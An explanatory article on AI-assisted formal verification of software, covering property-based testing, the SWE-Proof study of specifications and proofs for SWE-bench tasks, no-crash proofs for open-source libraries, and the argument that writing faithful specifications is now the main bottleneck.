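In property-based testing, the programmer writes a general rule instead of individual expected results. Random inputs can still miss a rare fault. Suppose a tool checks the faulty delivery-fee function against the full rule, using random whole-number totals from 0 to 10,000 and a coin toss for membership. Only a member who spends exactly 50 triggers the bug, which is about one input in 20,000, so 1,000 random orders have a 5% chance of including it. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which works out in advance whatever does not depend on the input. The company says the computing required then grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity instead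 of in direct proportion to it.

Fuzzers usually keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further. They don't need a rule for the right answer, because a crash is a fault whatever the answer should have been. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a fuzzer could run the delivery-fee function indefinitely without detecting that it overcharges.

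A program with a correctness proof can still have bugs in parts the proof does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a zlib program with a proof that decompression undoes compression for any input under 1 GB. Over 105 million runs, fuzzing found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs in unproved parts. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs rely on.

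The theorem applies only to files that the program itself compressed, so it guarantees nothing about damaged or malicious ones. It also doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it.

### SWE-Proof and the Matplotlib histogram

Real projects rarely come with specifications, and their code is too large to verify in full. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used three verification systems: Nagini, which checks type-annotated Python code; Lean; and Velvet, which works inside Lean but leaves most of the proving to a solver.

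One task came from a Matplotlib user whose histogram did not fit on its axis. Matplotlib had calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified outline that left out some of the points. The formal version of the task has four main parts:

1. **Specification.** The function must return the smallest box around a list of points, or no box if the list is empty. Every point (*x*, *y*) must satisfy *x*min ≤ *x* ≤ *x*max and *y*min ≤ *y* ≤ *y*max, and each side of the box must touch at least one point. Without the last condition, an enormous box would also qualify.
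2. **Assumption about unchanged code.** The fix calls an existing function that can return either the simplified outline or the full one. Ma and colleagues do not verify this function. They assume that, when asked to keep everything, it returns exactly the original points in order. They call such an assumption an axiom.
3. **Implementation.** A short Lean program starts with a box around the first point and widens it whenever a later point lies outside.
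4. **Proof.** A Lean proof shows that this program always meets the specification, given the axiom. The usual way to prove such a loop correct is to show that after each step, the box is the smallest one around the points so far. Once the loop has handled every point, this is the required result.

Matplotlib is written in Python, so the task also includes a Python patch that makes the same change. A Lean version of the original bug must fail verification, which confirms that the specification rules the bug out.

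Ma and colleagues checked these materials in several other ways. They made small changes to each implementation, as in mutation testing, and required most of the altered versions to fail. They used fuzzers to test the axioms on the real functions, and compared each implementation with the project's code on at least 100,000 inputs. They also had language models write correct and faulty implementations to test whether the specification could be used to distinguish them. The verifiers classified all 16,118 correctly.

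The agents that wrote the specifications could see the reference patch and the hidden tests, so the specifications include some of the developers' decisions that are not in the issue. In a scikit-learn task, for example, the user suggested capping some thresholds at 1, but the developers set the first one to infinity. A specification that matches the tests has to include that value. Depending on the system, Ma and colleagues allowed such disclosures in 11 to 37 of the 500 tasks.

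### What the counterexample search found

Claude Opus 4.8 first attempted the tasks with only the issue and the repository, and passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An auditing model then wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for one that the patch failed and the reference patch passed. On 58.2% of all the tasks, the patch passed the hidden tests and the auditing model found no such test.

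Ma and colleagues describe the difference as 26.8% of passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all tasks. The model passed 425 tasks, and the auditor overturned 134 of those passes, or about 32%.

The auditor counted any test on which a patch did worse than the reference patch, whether or not the issue required that behaviour, so this figure is not the share of passing patches that were wrong. Wang and colleagues had found differences in a similar share of patches, 29.6%, but estimated that only about 11% were wrong.

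Ma and colleagues then gave the model various kinds of help. The table shows how often its patches passed the hidden tests.

| What the model had besides the issue and repository | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
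| A verifier and a correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

The first and third rows involve no verifier, so each repeats a single result. A correct specification raised the score by about 10 points on average. Roughly 3 of those points can be attributed to the specification showing which functions to change.

Much of the remaining gain probably came from the information in the specification rather than the proof. When the model received a specification in structured English and no verifier, it passed the tests even more often, on 97.8% of tasks. A good description gives the model the requirements that the tests check, including details missing from the issue.

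Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. With the English specification, the counterexample search cut the score from 97.8% to 80.0%. With formal specifications, the score stayed between 93.6% and 95.0% when the model also had to prove its implementation correct and convince at least two of three judges that its patch made the same change. But the formal patches did not have to pass the counterexample search, which could have found differences in behaviour that the specification leaves out, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of formal specifications.

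### What models leave out of their own specifications

Writing its own specification did not help the model pass more tests, and the proofs filtered out few bad patches. Scores were still between 84.0% and 85.4% when a pass also required a proof against the model's own specification. The model could almost always prove that its code met that specification, even though an auditor had found differences in about a third of its earlier passing patches.

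To find out what was wrong with the specifications, Ma and colleagues had the model write them without a patch. Three auditing models then checked each one against five requirements:

- It allows every input that the correct code handles. For Django task 10973, a specification limited to text passwords would fail, because the reference patch also accepts numbers.
- It accepts correct implementations.
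- It rejects faulty ones.
- Its assumptions about unchanged code are true.
- It covers all the behaviour that the issue requires.

A majority of the auditors accepted 46.0% of the specifications in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean. Most failures concerned the last requirement, which Ma and colleagues call faithfulness. Between 37% and 52% of the specifications failed it, and no more than 16% failed any other requirement. Suppose a fix must change both the code that saves a setting and the code that reads it. If the specification covers only the saving, the model can prove its implementation correct even though the code still reads the setting wrongly.

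The audit also rejected 92% of the specifications the model had written for tasks it went on to fail, compared with 51% for tasks it passed. Hard tasks may lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Overlooking parts of the code may also matter. When the model knew where the fix belonged and wrote its own specification, it scored between 89.6% and 92.0% even with the proof required, slightly more than the 88.2% it scored with the location alone.

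### Limits of the guarantee

Ma and colleagues name three links in their method that no proof covers, including the one between what people want and the specification. Tests, the reference patch and auditing models can expose a mismatch, but nobody can prove that a formal statement matches an informal request.

A proof can also rely on axioms about the functions the code calls, and an axiom may not match its function. Fuzzing can show that an axiom is false but not that it is true. This matters more for the Nagini versions of the 500 tasks, which rely on 264 axioms, than for the Lean versions, which need only three because Lean can usually define the called function in full.

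The verified program still has to be connected to the Python patch that runs. In the Matplotlib task, the Lean program uses exact fractions, while Matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which can be rounded. An agent has to translate a Lean or Velvet implementation into Python before comparing it with the project's code. Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

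They also applied the method to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and 22 could not be expressed in any of the three systems. Their specifications describe the values that a function computes, but these tasks change something else:

- Sixteen move or rename code. In one from the web browser qutebrowser, the command `buffer` becomes `tab_select`.
- Two change how other code calls a function, for example by dropping a parameter.
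- Two change how the program stores data internally. One replaces a list with a tuple, a type of list that cannot be altered, with the same contents.
- Two change effects outside the computed values, such as how a process handles its input.

In each of these tasks, the tests give different results for the old and new code, even though the computed values they depend on are the same. If the new code satisfies a specification of those values, the old code does too, whereas an ordinary test can check a name or a parameter directly.

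For the tasks that could be formally specified, the specifications cover only a small part of each change. The average reference patch in SWE-bench Pro adds or removes about 146 lines, but the Nagini specifications describe an average of 1.2 functions. The agents focused on the behaviour that the hidden tests check, so other parts of a patch may have neither a test nor a proof.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

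Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Theorem on proofs about much larger amounts of existing code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each has one or more small test programs that pass the fuzzer's input to some of the library's functions. The team compiled these programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, and turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal specification. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

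EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs cover more inputs than a fuzzer could ever try.

The guarantee applies to a model of the computer in which the program runs as a single thread, has all its code in one file and uses a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes assumptions about how Linux and the processor behave. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the model leaves out multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour. Functions that the test programs never call may still crash.

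A library can also meet the guarantee and still give wrong answers. The faulty delivery-fee function would pass, because it always exits normally. So these proofs remove the uncertainty about untested inputs, but they use the same narrow standard of correctness as the fuzzer.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired version. The proofs total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for one program of 18,000 machine instructions.

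In a separate part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof didn't establish that the interpreter behaves like the standard Python interpreter, so the team tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

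### Specification writing as the bottleneck

Other recent projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) studied libsignal, the software behind the Signal protocol for encrypted messaging. They proved, for instance, that it provides forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code.

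AI agents at Google wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for this, and Lean's kernel checked them. The kernel cannot check whether the specifications and the description of the processor are right, so people have to trust those, which total about 26,000 lines. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Reviewing the 26,000 lines is a lot of work, but less than reading the proofs, which are about 250 times as long.

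Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in formal verification, so they have an interest in the skill of writing specifications and models remaining scarce, but the SWE-Proof results support their argument. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software development kit, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They accept that the bugs were real but object that when an AI model both chooses the specification and writes the proof, the result does not establish that the code is correct.

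The phrase "formally verified" can hide this distinction. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that people use the phrase to mean many different things. It could mean that a library doesn't crash, that a messaging protocol doesn't leak secrets, or that a function draws the right box.

For some kinds of work, people can write one specification and use it many times. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project in which AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations correct. The project took about two person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Every Lean statement must mean the same as its original, so the team wrote a program that generates the specification for each translation. Longer texts therefore need no extra human effort on specifications.

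This doesn't work for most GitHub issues, because each asks for something different and needs a specification of its own.
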